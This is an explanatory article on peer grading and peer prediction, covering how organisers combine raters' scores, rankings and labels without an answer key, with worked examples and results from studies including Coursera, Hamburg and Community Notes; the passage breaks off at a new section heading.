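# Peer grading and peer prediction: judging workers by one another's ratings when there is no answer key

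## The problem of judging work without an answer key

Peer grading and peer prediction are two ways of judging work when nobody has an answer key. In peer grading, the people who did the work score or rank one another's work, and the results decide grades, pay or selection. In peer prediction, an organiser pays each rater by a formula that compares their report with other raters' reports.

Peer grading and peer prediction start from the same situation. An organiser has many pieces of work, or items, to judge, such as essays, photograph labels or funding proposals. The organiser also has plenty of raters, who may be people or computer models, but lacks the ground truth, meaning the correct judgement of each item, or the money to establish it for more than a few items.

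People often have to judge work without an answer key. Lecturers with large classes have students mark one another's essays, which lightens the marking load, as the literature review *Optimizing Peer Grading* (2025) notes. Companies pay strangers online to label the images that train vision systems. Funding agencies ask panels to score grant proposals, and astronomers who compete for telescope time may have to rank one another's requests. Developers of language models collect people's opinions on which of two model answers is better, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training the models themselves. In all such cases, according to *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), raters have informative but imperfect impressions, more effort gives better judgements, and there is often no objective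 truth to check a report against.

An answer key can be missing for different reasons. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where there is no true answer, as with personal preferences, from cases where the truth is difficult or impossible to observe. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) add some less obvious reasons in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which gave peer prediction its name. The facts may be known only to people who have no duty to reveal them, as when only a product's owners know how often it breaks down. The facts may also arrive too late to motivate anyone. Or the raters may determine the outcome. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can always make the outcome agree with a negative rating.

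What a good set of reports looks like depends on which case applies. An organiser collecting temperature readings wants the true value. Faltings (2023) points out in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information* that hotel reviewers apply different criteria, and the organiser can only hope to learn how opinions are distributed.

### Why hidden test questions do not settle it

In crowdsourcing, an organiser gives out work to strangers through an open call. A standard way to check its quality is to mix in questions with known answers and mark those automatically. The organiser then uses a worker's score on them to estimate the quality of everything else that worker submits. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) report in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* that researchers consider this one of the most objective measures of a worker's performance.

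Where right answers exist, testing workers against them can improve their work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around every face in a photograph. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers tried five standard remedies, including bonuses, pay per face and splitting the job into smaller parts, but only test questions that showed workers how accurate they had been improved quality. The best version raised the accuracy of the boxes by about 7.5% over work without such questions.

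But somebody has to supply the answers to the test questions, and organisers turn to crowds largely because true answers are hard to get. Test questions are therefore hardest to produce where they are most needed. A small stock of them also becomes less useful over time, since workers who see the same questions repeatedly learn to recognise and flag them. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb, from studies in which workers estimated quantities such as prices, that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. Someone who labels 400 pictures would get 20 test questions, which is tolerable, but for a student who grades five essays, about two of the five would have to be tests.

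Random tests are also less reliable when most questions have the same answer. If nine pictures in ten contain no tumour, a worker who always answers "no tumour" will pass about nine tests in ten without looking at the pictures. Daniel and colleagues cite research that found heavily skewed answers to be the biggest threat to this kind of testing.

Open-ended work raises a more basic difficulty, because there may be no single correct answer to record. Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing*, list three assumptions behind most quality controls: the candidate answers are independent of one another, they come from a finite set, and each task has one true answer that an exact measure can identify. Translations, stories and plans violate these assumptions. Two workers will rarely hand in the same translation, and both versions may be fine. It is also hard to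 measure with software how close each submission comes to a model answer, because programs that turn texts into numbers for comparison capture different aspects of meaning, as Chai and colleagues explain. The choice of program therefore affects which submissions look close.

A test score is also better evidence for some kinds of work than for others. A labeller's pictures resemble one another, so a record on some of them is decent evidence about the rest. Each grant proposal is a one-off, so an applicant could pass any number of tests and still send in a poor one, and someone has to read it. An organiser can pay an expert to judge a few items and compare the raters' reports with the expert's, but these spot checks test the raters instead of the work, and each one requires an expert judgement.

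### Two things to find out, and two meanings of "peer"

The organiser usually wants to know how good each item is and which workers are good. A lecturer needs marks for this week's essays, while a labelling company may care more about whom to hire again. An organiser can learn one without learning the other. The average of many careless ratings may put essays in roughly the right order without showing who read them carefully, and a good writer may be a poor judge of other people's writing.

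An organiser who knew which raters were reliable could use their reports to identify the good items, or could work from known good items to identify the unreliable raters, but at the outset the organiser knows neither. One option is to have people rate the ratings, as the news site Slashdot did with its moderators. Miller and colleagues object that the people who rate the ratings must then be motivated too, and that they could have spent the effort on rating more items.

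In peer grading, participants report on one another's work and the organiser combines the reports into a score for each piece. In peer selection, a closely related method, the organiser uses the reports to choose the few participants who win a prize, a grant or a place. Peer prediction aims to influence the raters' behaviour by rewarding them most for careful, honest reports, which the organiser can then combine in any way.

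Olckers and Walsh (2022) warn in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* against confusing two meanings of "peer." In peer grading and peer selection, a peer is a competitor. Raters have work in the same pool and may improve their own position by rating a rival harshly. In peer prediction, a peer is only a fellow rater, someone else who looked at the same restaurant, photograph or manuscript. The standard theory of peer prediction assumes that raters have no stake in how the item fares and care only about the payment. A theorem that rests on this assumption may not hold in a classroom.

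An organiser can use peer grading and peer prediction together. A lecturer could set essay marks by peer grading and use a peer-prediction formula to give each student credit for marking well. Classmates' ratings would then help determine both a student's essay mark and the student's credit for marking. The credit for honest marking has to outweigh whatever the student could gain by marking a rival down.

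### How a report goes wrong

A report can mislead the organiser through error, laziness, collusion or self-interest.

Raters can make honest mistakes even when they try to judge well. Some of these errors are noise, which differs from rater to rater, and some are bias, which many raters may share. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (2026), a review of how students regard the practice, recommends combining several reviewers' scores to make final grades more accurate. This works well against independent noise but not against shared bias. If the whole class overrates essays with long words in them, a larger panel will also overrate them, and will do so more consistently.

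Laziness means reporting without looking properly. Miller and colleagues attribute it to the fact that forming an opinion takes time and effort, while the benefit goes to other people. Paying for reports brings in more of them but does not prevent laziness. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, observe that some people will answer large numbers of questions just for the reward, without trying to be accurate.

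Raters collude when they coordinate on reports that benefit them but have little to do with the items. Faltings describes image labellers who earn money whenever their labels match. They could all write "horse" under every picture and collect the full reward without looking at any of them. They don't need to talk to one another if one answer is an obvious enough choice for everyone to settle on it.

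Self-interest covers any stake a rater has in the verdict. The most obvious stake is competition for a grade or a prize. Miller and colleagues mention raters who want to be nice, who fear retaliation, or who hope their opinions will make them look good. Faltings adds internet customers who report a worse connection than they have because their contract promises compensation for bad service.

When a student gives a weak essay a high mark, the student may have misjudged it, skipped reading it, struck a deal, or done a friend a favour, and a reader can't tell which from the mark alone. These problems have different remedies, which can work against each other. For example, paying raters for matching their colleagues gives a lazy rater some reason to look at the work, but it also gives a group of raters a reason to agree on an answer in advance.

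### Signals, priors, equilibria and scoring rules

Four terms from economics and statistics make it possible to state these problems exactly.

A rater's signal is what the rater perceives about an item after looking at it. The organiser never sees the signal, only the report. An honest report matches the signal, but it can still be false if the signal is misleading.

The prior is the set of probabilities that raters assign to items and signals before looking at the work. A rater who knows that most essays in a course are decent has a prior that favours "decent", and will still lean somewhat that way after a bad first impression. The basic model of Miller and colleagues assumes that all raters hold the same prior, which is convenient but not very realistic.

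An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per rater, from which no rater gains by departing alone. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if a rater can do no better than to report honestly when everyone else does. This does not guarantee that people will be honest. Miller and colleagues note that when the organiser pays nothing, every set of strategies is an equilibrium, because no one gains by changing. They therefore look for payments that make honesty strictly better than the alternatives. Even then, a scheme can have several equilibria. If raters are paid for matching labels, for example, it is also an equilibrium for all of them to label every picture "horse". Theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports carry no information about the pictures.

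A proper scoring rule is a formula for paying forecasters under which they maximise their expected pay by stating their real probabilities. The most natural formula, which pays forecasters the probability they stated for the outcome that occurs, is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain has a 70% chance. Stating 70% pays 0.70 if it rains and 0.30 if it stays dry, so the forecaster expects to earn 0.58. Claiming to be certain of rain pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, which raises the expected pay to 0.70. The quadratic scoring rule is proper. It pays twice the stated probability of the outcome that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. Under this rule, the same forecaster expects to earn 0.58 by stating 70%, 0.40 by claiming certainty and 0.50 by stating 50%.

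Scoring rules need an outcome to compare a forecast with, such as the next day's weather. An organiser without ground truth has no such outcome, so the original peer-prediction method used another rater's report instead. This can only work if one rater's signal helps predict what another rater is likely to see, and a small example shows how much it might help.

### A running example

An item is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1. A rater sees "good" with probability 0.8 if the item is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Every rater knows these probabilities, and raters' errors are independent given the item's quality.

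Suppose 900 of 1,000 items are good and 100 are bad. The first rater sees "good" on 720 of the good items and 20 of the bad ones, 740 in all. So a rater sees "good" 74% of the time and "bad" 26% of the time.

A second rater now looks at the same items. The first rater saw "good" on 740 of them, of which 720 are good and 20 are bad. The second rater sees "good" on 80% of those good items (576) and 20% of the bad ones (4), for a total of 580 out of 740, or a probability of 0.78. The first rater saw "bad" on the other 260 items, of which 180 are good and 80 are bad. The second rater sees "good" on 144 of those good items and 16 of the bad ones, for a total of 160 out of 260, or a probability of 0.62.

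| | Second rater sees "good" | Second rater sees "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater sees "good" | 580 | 160 | 740 |
| First rater sees "bad" | 160 | 100 | 260 |

Peer prediction depends on the difference between 0.78 and 0.62. Miller and colleagues call this property stochastic relevance, meaning that what one rater sees changes the probability of what another will see. If the two probabilities were equal, no comparison of reports could distinguish a rater who looked at the work from one who guessed.

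Both probabilities are also above one half, so a rater who has just seen "bad" still expects the next rater to see "good". That expectation is correct because 180 of those 260 items are good. A rater paid only for matching a colleague would then do better to report "good" than to report what they saw.

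## Turning peer ratings into scores for the work

Peer ratings form a table with a row for each item, a column for each rater and mostly empty cells. In a class of 200 where each student marks five essays, only 1,000 of the 40,000 cells contain a number. An organiser has to turn each sparse row into one score. The standard methods for doing this assume that raters report what they really think, so the methods try to correct only for error.

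### Averages and majorities

The simplest score is the mean of the ratings an item received. The median, or middle rating, protects better against a single extreme rating. If four students give an essay 70, 72, 74 and 7, the mean is about 56 and the median is 71. The mean can also be too low for flawless work. If six people mark a flawless piece of homework, one of them will often deduct something, and the others can't make up for it by awarding more than full marks.

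When raters choose between categories instead of giving numbers, a majority vote can combine their ratings. Suppose five raters judge an item independently and each is right 80% of the time. All five are right 33% of the time, exactly four 41%, and exactly three 20%, so the majority is right 94% of the time.

The gain comes from the raters judging independently. Suppose all five copy one person's judgement on half the items. On those items the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as the person they copied, and overall accuracy falls to 87%.

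### Correcting for harsh and generous graders

Averages treat all graders alike, although some are stricter than others. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, built a model that allows for this in massive open online courses, or MOOCs, where thousands of students may hand in the same assignment. Each grade in the model is a sum of three parts:

grade = true score of the work + bias of the grader + noise

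The bias is the number of points a grader tends to add or take off. The noise varies from one piece of work to the next, following a bell curve centred on zero. Some graders have more noise than others, and a reliable grader is one with little noise, however strict they are. The model also assumes that true scores cluster around a class average and that biases average zero across graders.

Suppose three students give an essay 62, 60 and 75, and the model estimates their biases at -8, -10 and 0, meaning that the first two grade harshly. The raw mean is 65.7. Subtracting the biases changes the grades to 70, 70 and 75 and raises the mean to 71.7.

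The model can also give noisier graders less weight. The best weight for a grade is inversely proportional to the square of the grader's noise, so if the third grader's noise is typically twice as large as the others', that grade gets a quarter of the weight of each of the others. The corrected score is then 70.6. The full model also pulls each score somewhat towards the class average, most strongly when the work has few grades or noisy ones.

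The program has to estimate the graders' biases from the same grades it uses to estimate the true scores, so it alternates between the two until the estimates stop changing much. This took seven seconds on the first course that Piech and colleagues analysed.

Correcting for graders' biases only works if their assignments overlap. A student who gives an average grade of 62 may be harsh or may have received weak essays, and you can tell which by looking at what others gave the same essays. If a class were split into two halves, each marking only essays from its own half, you could raise every true score in one half by 10 points and lower the bias of every grader there by 10, and the model would predict exactly the same grades. Only its starting assumptions about averages would favour one version over the other. The same adjustment can be made to the whole class, so peer grades alone can't show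 that everyone is too generous.

Having staff also mark some of the work solves both problems, but this takes staff time. *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018) estimates a student's bias as the average difference between the student's grades and the staff's on the work both have marked.

### How much the correction gains

Piech and colleagues tested their model on two runs of a Coursera course on human-computer interaction, with 7,240 students and 63,199 peer grades. Coursera normally gave each submission the median of four classmates' grades. A few submissions had about 160 grades each because the course used them to check the system. For each of these, the researchers repeatedly drew four grades at random, estimated a score from them and compared it with the mean of all the students' grades for that submission.

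Their best model reduced the typical error (the root mean square) from 7.95 percentage points to 5.30 in the first run and from 6.43 to 4.73 in the second. These are cuts of 33% and 26%, although the paper reports the second as 31%. Correcting for bias accounted for about 95% of the improvement. Estimating how noisy each grader was added almost nothing, because each student gave only four or five grades, too few to measure noise. In simulations, estimating noise helped only when students graded more than ten pieces each. Collecting a fifth grade for each submission reduced the error further, to 4.19 and 4.36 points.

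This test measured the model's scores against the students' consensus rather than the staff's grade. Piech and colleagues chose the consensus because they thought staff and students differed mainly where the marking instructions were ambiguous. The test therefore shows that the model can use four grades to predict the consensus of a much larger group of students, but not whether that consensus is right.

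*Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2015) used a stricter standard and got a less encouraging result. Teaching assistants at the University of Hamburg marked all the homework of 219 students, who also marked one another's. Each submission received about six peer grades, and each student gave about 57 over the semester, so there was plenty of data on every grader. In simulations, a model of the same type with only four grades per submission was as accurate as the plain mean with nine. On the real grades, it did no better than the plain mean. Adding some of the assistants' grades to the model did not help.

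The Hamburg students differed little in strictness, so the model had little bias to remove. Their worst errors came from not understanding the material. Most of the students gave high marks to some proofs that the assistants had given zero, because they had missed the mistake. Bias correction cannot help much when most graders believe a false proof. It seems most useful where graders roughly agree about what is good but differ in how generously they mark it, as they might for a web design.

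### Categories and the Dawid-Skene model

Subtracting a bias makes no sense when the ratings are categories, such as diagnoses. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with this case in medicine, where they wanted to know how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true response.

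Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater reports each category when the truth is a given category. A lenient rater might have this one:

| | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Item is good | 95% | 5% |
| Item is bad | 60% | 40% |

This rater seldom calls a good item bad, so a "bad" rating from them is strong evidence, while a "good" rating is weak evidence. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

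The calculation starts with a guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. The first step estimates each item's true category, taking the confusion matrices as given. For each possible category, the program multiplies the category's overall frequency by each rater's probability of giving the rating they gave if that category were the true one. It then scales the results to add up to 100%.

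In the running example, 90% of items are good and every rater is right 80% of the time. If two raters call an item "bad" and one calls it "good", the product for "good" is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0288, and for "bad" it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0128. The item therefore has a 69% probability of being good, even though the majority called it bad. If the one favourable vote came from the lenient rater in the table, the probability would drop to 47%.

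The second step estimates each rater's error rates, taking those probabilities as given. An item with a 69% probability of being good counts as 0.69 of a good item and 0.31 of a bad one. Suppose the items a rater judged add up to 80 good ones, and the items the rater called "bad" account for 16 of those 80. The estimate is then that this rater calls good items "bad" 20% of the time. The program also updates how common each category is, then repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure".

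But this model has many quantities to estimate. With K categories, each rater's matrix has K × (K - 1) free entries. A class of 100 students who use five letter grades would have 2,000 entries to estimate, but if each student marks five essays, there are only 500 grades to estimate them from. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) treats the resulting overfitting as the model's main weakness and proposes simpler versions, including one with a single matrix for all raters.

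With too little data, the estimates also tend to land on exactly 0% or 100%. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, this happened even in Dawid and Skene's own paper. This is a serious fault because the first step multiplies probabilities. If a rater's estimated chance of calling a bad item "good" is 0%, one "good" from that rater outweighs any number of opposing ratings. The usual remedy is to start with a mild assumption about the matrices that keeps every entry above zero.

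Researchers now use the model to combine labels from language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several language models label the same items and each is likely to have its own systematic bias, and reports that it beats majority voting when their errors follow different patterns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language models. When two raters disagree, there is no majority, so the starting point matters a great deal. The study set it using 400 examples labelled by people.

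### Scores or rankings

An organiser can keep strict and generous graders from distorting the results by asking for rankings instead of scores. A grader who takes 8 points off every essay still ranks them in the same order. Raman and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, add that the steps on a student's private scale may be uneven, with a different gap between A+ and A than between C+ and C. Subtracting a fixed bias from that student's grades would not correct the unevenness.

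Rankings also leave out how good the essays are. Five excellent essays and five poor ones both get ranks from first to fifth, so a decent essay grouped with excellent ones will look bad. The organiser has to combine many small, overlapping rankings to get the overall order.

The simplest way to turn peer rankings into scores is the Borda count. A grader with k papers gives k points to the best, k - 1 to the next and so on, and the organiser adds up each paper's points. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014), in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*, showed that no method can guarantee the correct complete order unless every two papers appear together in some grader's pile. In a class of 10,000, each student would have to rank at least 101 papers. An approximate order requires far fewer. In their simulations, graders of very uneven ability ranked eight papers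 each, and the Borda count put more than 88% of pairs in the right order.

Borda counts only a paper's total points and ignores how its ranks are spread. With six graders per paper and six papers in each pile, a paper ranked 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6 gets 26 points, and one ranked 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 gets 27. The first may well be the better paper, ranked low by two careless graders. Even so, *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2016) searched a broad class of rules that could treat such patterns differently and found Borda to be the best for graders who make no mistakes and very close to the best otherwise.

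Other methods recover scores from comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a grader prefers essay A to essay B is 1 / (1 + e^-(a - b)), where a and b are the essays' hidden scores. An essay wins half the time against one with the same score, and 73% of the time against one that scores a point lower. The program looks for the scores that make the observed preferences most likely. As with estimating biases, the comparisons must link all the essays together.

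Whether people compare more accurately than they score is a question for experiment. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Mechanical Turk, 100 for each task. Some gave numbers, and others chose the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Five of the tasks had known answers:

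| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every case. But a comparison has only two possible answers, while scores also show how far apart two items are. When Shah and colleagues estimated the quantities from five workers' answers, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where comparing had been only a little more accurate, scores gave slightly less error (0.350 against 0.358). They advise organisers to try both methods on a few items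 with known answers and to choose comparisons if these are much less noisy.

Evidence from classrooms is less favourable to rankings, partly because most studies collected scores and converted them to rankings afterwards. Converting scores discards the gaps between them without gaining the accuracy of a direct comparison. *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs* (Shah, Bradley and colleagues, 2013) converted 7,242 grades from a later run of the Coursera course and tried to predict which of two submissions a grader would prefer. Predictions from the median grade were wrong 24.1% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the Bradley-Terry model and 24.2% for a version of that model that gave more weight to students whose own work was good.

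Raman and Joachims also converted scores to rankings, in a class of about 170 students, and found that rankings did about as well as scores. Most methods ordered 20% to 30% of pairs differently from the instructor, compared with 50% for a random order, and averaging the scores worked surprisingly well. A single teaching assistant's grades differed from the instructor's final grades on about 22% of pairs, even though the instructor had seen the assistants' grades first. On the project reports, two assistants disagreed on 34% of pairs. Much of the disagreement between students and staff may therefore come from inconsistent grading by the staff.

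Students in the Hamburg course ranked submissions directly on one of the six exercise sheets, and the results were poor. Many told Sajjadi and colleagues that they had taken less care because they could rank five submissions without studying the details. The speed of ranking, an advantage on Mechanical Turk, made it easier for them to skip the reading. On the other sheets, the researchers converted scores into rankings, but most students had marked only two submissions. Converting two scores leaves only one comparison, and the plain mean of the scores did clearly better.

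Rankings work better than scores when graders use very different scales and each sees a fair number of items. Scores are the better choice when graders are about equally strict, when each sees only two or three items, or when the size of the gaps between items matters, as it does for a pass mark.

### When raters make the same mistakes

All these methods assume that raters' errors are independent given an item's true quality. In other words, among items of the same quality, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The Dawid-Skene model relies on this assumption when it multiplies the raters' probabilities together.

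If the independence assumption fails, the result is less accurate than the calculation suggests. The five raters described earlier are each right 80% of the time and copy one judgement on half the items. If good and bad items are equally common and all five raters call an item "good", a calculation that assumes independence gives a 99.9% probability that it is good. The true probability is 85%, because the five votes are often one judgement repeated. Copying also limits the benefit of hiring more raters. A very large independent panel would almost always be right, but with this much copying no panel can be right more than 90% of the time.

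Some methods adjust for repeated evidence. *BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading microscope slides of tissue, has one AI model label each slide several times from different views. It then scales the votes so that a slide's labels together count as one vote. With this adjustment, a version of Dawid-Skene identified the model's main misreadings, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without using any correct labels.

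Correcting for a shared mistake is harder when the organiser doesn't know which raters share it. Suppose most students in a class have the same misconception and accept false proofs, while one student who understands the material marks those proofs down. Because the others agree with one another, the Dawid-Skene model will tend to estimate that they are accurate and that this student is unreliable. It will then give this student's judgements less weight on other work as well.

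## Picking out good contributors by agreement and by rank

An organiser who will use the same people again wants to know which of them to keep. The Dawid-Skene model estimates each rater's error rates, but many organisers use simpler rules. Some keep the raters who agree with the rest, and some give the most weight to people whose own work has earned good ratings.

### Keeping the raters who agree

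An agreement filter scores raters by how often they match the majority of the other raters, and drops those who fall below a threshold. In the earlier example, the majority of five independent raters, each 80% accurate, was right 94% of the time. If there are two possible answers, a sixth rater with the same accuracy matches that majority on about 77% of items (both are right on 75.4% and both are wrong on 1.2%). Someone who guesses matches it on 50%. A threshold of 65% would separate the two, given enough items. With only five items, a guesser has a 19% chance of matching the majority at least four times and passing.

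The general rule is simple. If a rater is right with probability a and the benchmark with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a × p + (1 - a) × (1 - p)

If the benchmark is right with probability p, each extra point of accuracy therefore changes a rater's expected agreement with it by 2p - 1 points. At p = 94%, expected agreement rises by 0.88 points. At 50%, accuracy makes no difference to expected agreement, and below 50%, more accurate raters are expected to agree with the benchmark less.

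Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, derived this formula and tested the idea on four sets of yes-or-no decisions whose correct answers were known. They measured each person's average agreement with all the others and compared it with the person's accuracy using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when both measures rank people in exactly the same order.

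| Task | People | Items | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Spotting melanoma in skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting political and economic events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The researchers also chose people by their agreement on some items and checked their accuracy on others. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify good performers reliably. The best performers made similar decisions, while the weak ones made different mistakes from one another. Groups of three people who tended to agree also made better majority decisions than groups who tended to disagree, although the usual advice is to build diverse teams.

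Raw agreement is a poor measure when most items have the same answer. In the running example, where 90% of items are good, a majority of five raters says "good" on 85% of items. A lazy rater who always reports "good" therefore matches the majority 85% of the time, while an honest rater with 80% accuracy matches it only 77% of the time. A filter set at 80% would keep the lazy rater and drop the honest one. Organisers can avoid this by using the kappa statistic, which Kurvers and colleagues mention as a possible refinement. It measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so anyone who always gives the same answer scores zero.

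The people in these four data sets also had nothing to gain by agreeing. Raters who know that an organiser is filtering them do have a reason to agree.

### The rater filter in Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, filters raters by agreement in its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. With a plain average, the political side with more raters would decide which notes appear. X's model therefore adds a term for political outlook to the familiar correction for lenient raters. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give its core as:

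rating = overall average + leniency of the rater + helpfulness of the note + (outlook of the rater × outlook of the note)

The program estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone. Outlooks can be positive or negative, so the last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, and it accounts for part of a favourable rating. To get a high helpfulness score, a note needs better ratings than outlook alone would predict, which usually means support from both sides. X shows a note publicly if its helpfulness reaches 0.4, on a scale where a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0.

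X has changed the details over the years. In the version that Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes, the program scores all the notes, discards some of the raters, and scores the notes again using only the ratings of those who remain. To stay in, a rater needs at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66 on this formula:

(ratings that matched the note's final status - 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / valid ratings

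A valid rating is one the rater made before they could have known the result. It must come within 48 hours of the note's creation and generally before the note receives a status. The 48-hour limit exists because X publishes the ratings after that. Ratings of notes that never reach a clear verdict do not count. Someone with 20 valid ratings, 15 of which matched the result, scores 0.75 and stays in. If that person had also rated one badly abusive note as helpful, the score would drop to 0.25. For raters who write notes, the share of their notes that end up "helpful" must also be at least five times the share that end up "not helpful".

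This filter is more careful than plain agreement with a majority, because the benchmark is a verdict that both sides tend to support. But it still rewards raters for predicting the verdict. In September 2022 Twitter also tied privileges to these predictions, announcing that new contributors would start with a score of zero, earn points by correctly identifying helpful and unhelpful notes, and be able to write notes once they reached five.

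Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed the raters' outlooks week by week to see how behaviour changed. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between shared outlook and favourable ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Posts on controversial subjects also received relatively fewer notes.

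The researchers conclude that people in the minority started rating strategically. The fall in the correlation could also mean that raters became fairer, which is what X would want. One piece of evidence for strategic rating is that people who were rating before the change shifted more than people who joined after it. But a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the new rule, because the site was changing in other ways, including its sale to Elon Musk that October.

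The proposed alternative judges raters by consistency. The program predicts each person's rating from the note, the person's leniency and their outlook, then gives more weight to people whose actual ratings stay close to those predictions. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep their influence if they disagree consistently. This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's own algorithm did, but predicting how people will rate a note doesn't establish whether the note is accurate.

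### Weighting raters by their own grades

In peer grading, the organiser can also judge raters by the quality of their own work. Most systems ignore this and treat all students as equally credible, according to *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022). *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment* (Walsh, 2014) proposed giving more weight to grades from people who have high grades themselves.

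The difficulty is that everyone's grade depends on everyone else's. PeerRank deals with this in the same way as PageRank, the method that ranks a web page by the ranks of the pages that link to it. It starts from the plain averages and then updates every grade repeatedly:

new grade of i = (1 - α) × old grade of i + α × (sum over all j of X_j × A_ij) / (sum over all j of X_j)

Here A_ij, between 0 and 1, is the grade person j gave to person i's work, and X_j is j's own current grade. The fraction is an average of the grades i received, weighted by the graders' own grades. α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much each round changes the grades and makes little difference to the final result.

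Suppose three students grade everyone's work, including their own, and α is 0.5. Carl gives himself full marks and marks the other two down.

| Work by | Ana's grade | Ben's grade | Carl's grade | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
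| Carl | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

In the first round, Ana's weighted average is (0.70 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.4) / 1.90 = 0.73, and her new grade is halfway between that and 0.70. Carl's grade falls, so his opinions count for less in the next round, which lowers his grade again. The grades eventually settle, with Carl at 0.41 instead of 0.50.

The basic rule gives students no reason to grade carefully, so Walsh added a version that gives students credit towards their own grade when the grades they give are close to the final ones. Olckers and Walsh class this version among the methods that reward consensus. A higher grade can hurt the student who receives it if more of the student's support then comes from people who grade badly.

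PeerRank assumes that people who do good work are good judges of other people's work. Walsh's simulations build in this assumption, so they do not test it. A simulated student whose true mark is 72% also marks each of a classmate's answers correctly 72% of the time. In these simulations, with 10 to 20 students and a typical mark of 70%, PeerRank's error was less than a third of the plain average's. It lost its advantage when typical marks fell below about 60%, because the graders were then not much better than chance.

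On real essays it did much less well. García-Martínez, Cerezo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights*, used 91 essays from an online philosophy course. Three classmates and the instructor graded each one. The researchers then compared several ways of combining the classmates' grades:

| Method | Correlation with the instructor's grades |
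|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.52 |
| PeerRank | 0.51 |
| PeerRank with credit for accurate grading | 0.38 |
| Mean weighted by the graders' quiz marks | 0.74 |
| Median weighted by the graders' quiz marks | 0.77 |

The quizzes were multiple-choice tests after each chapter, with answers set by the instructor. These results suggest that students who know the subject grade better, but three peer grades are too few to identify them. The improvement from weighting by quiz marks is surprisingly large. Nearly two thirds of the students averaged 70% or more on the quizzes, so most of the weights were similar, and similar weights usually change a mean only slightly. The finding comes from a single course and needs repeating.

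The Coursera grades that Shah, Bradley and colleagues analysed also give the premise some support. Their model predicted better when it gave more weight to good students' rankings, though still no better than the unweighted median.

### Ranks that workers earn from one another

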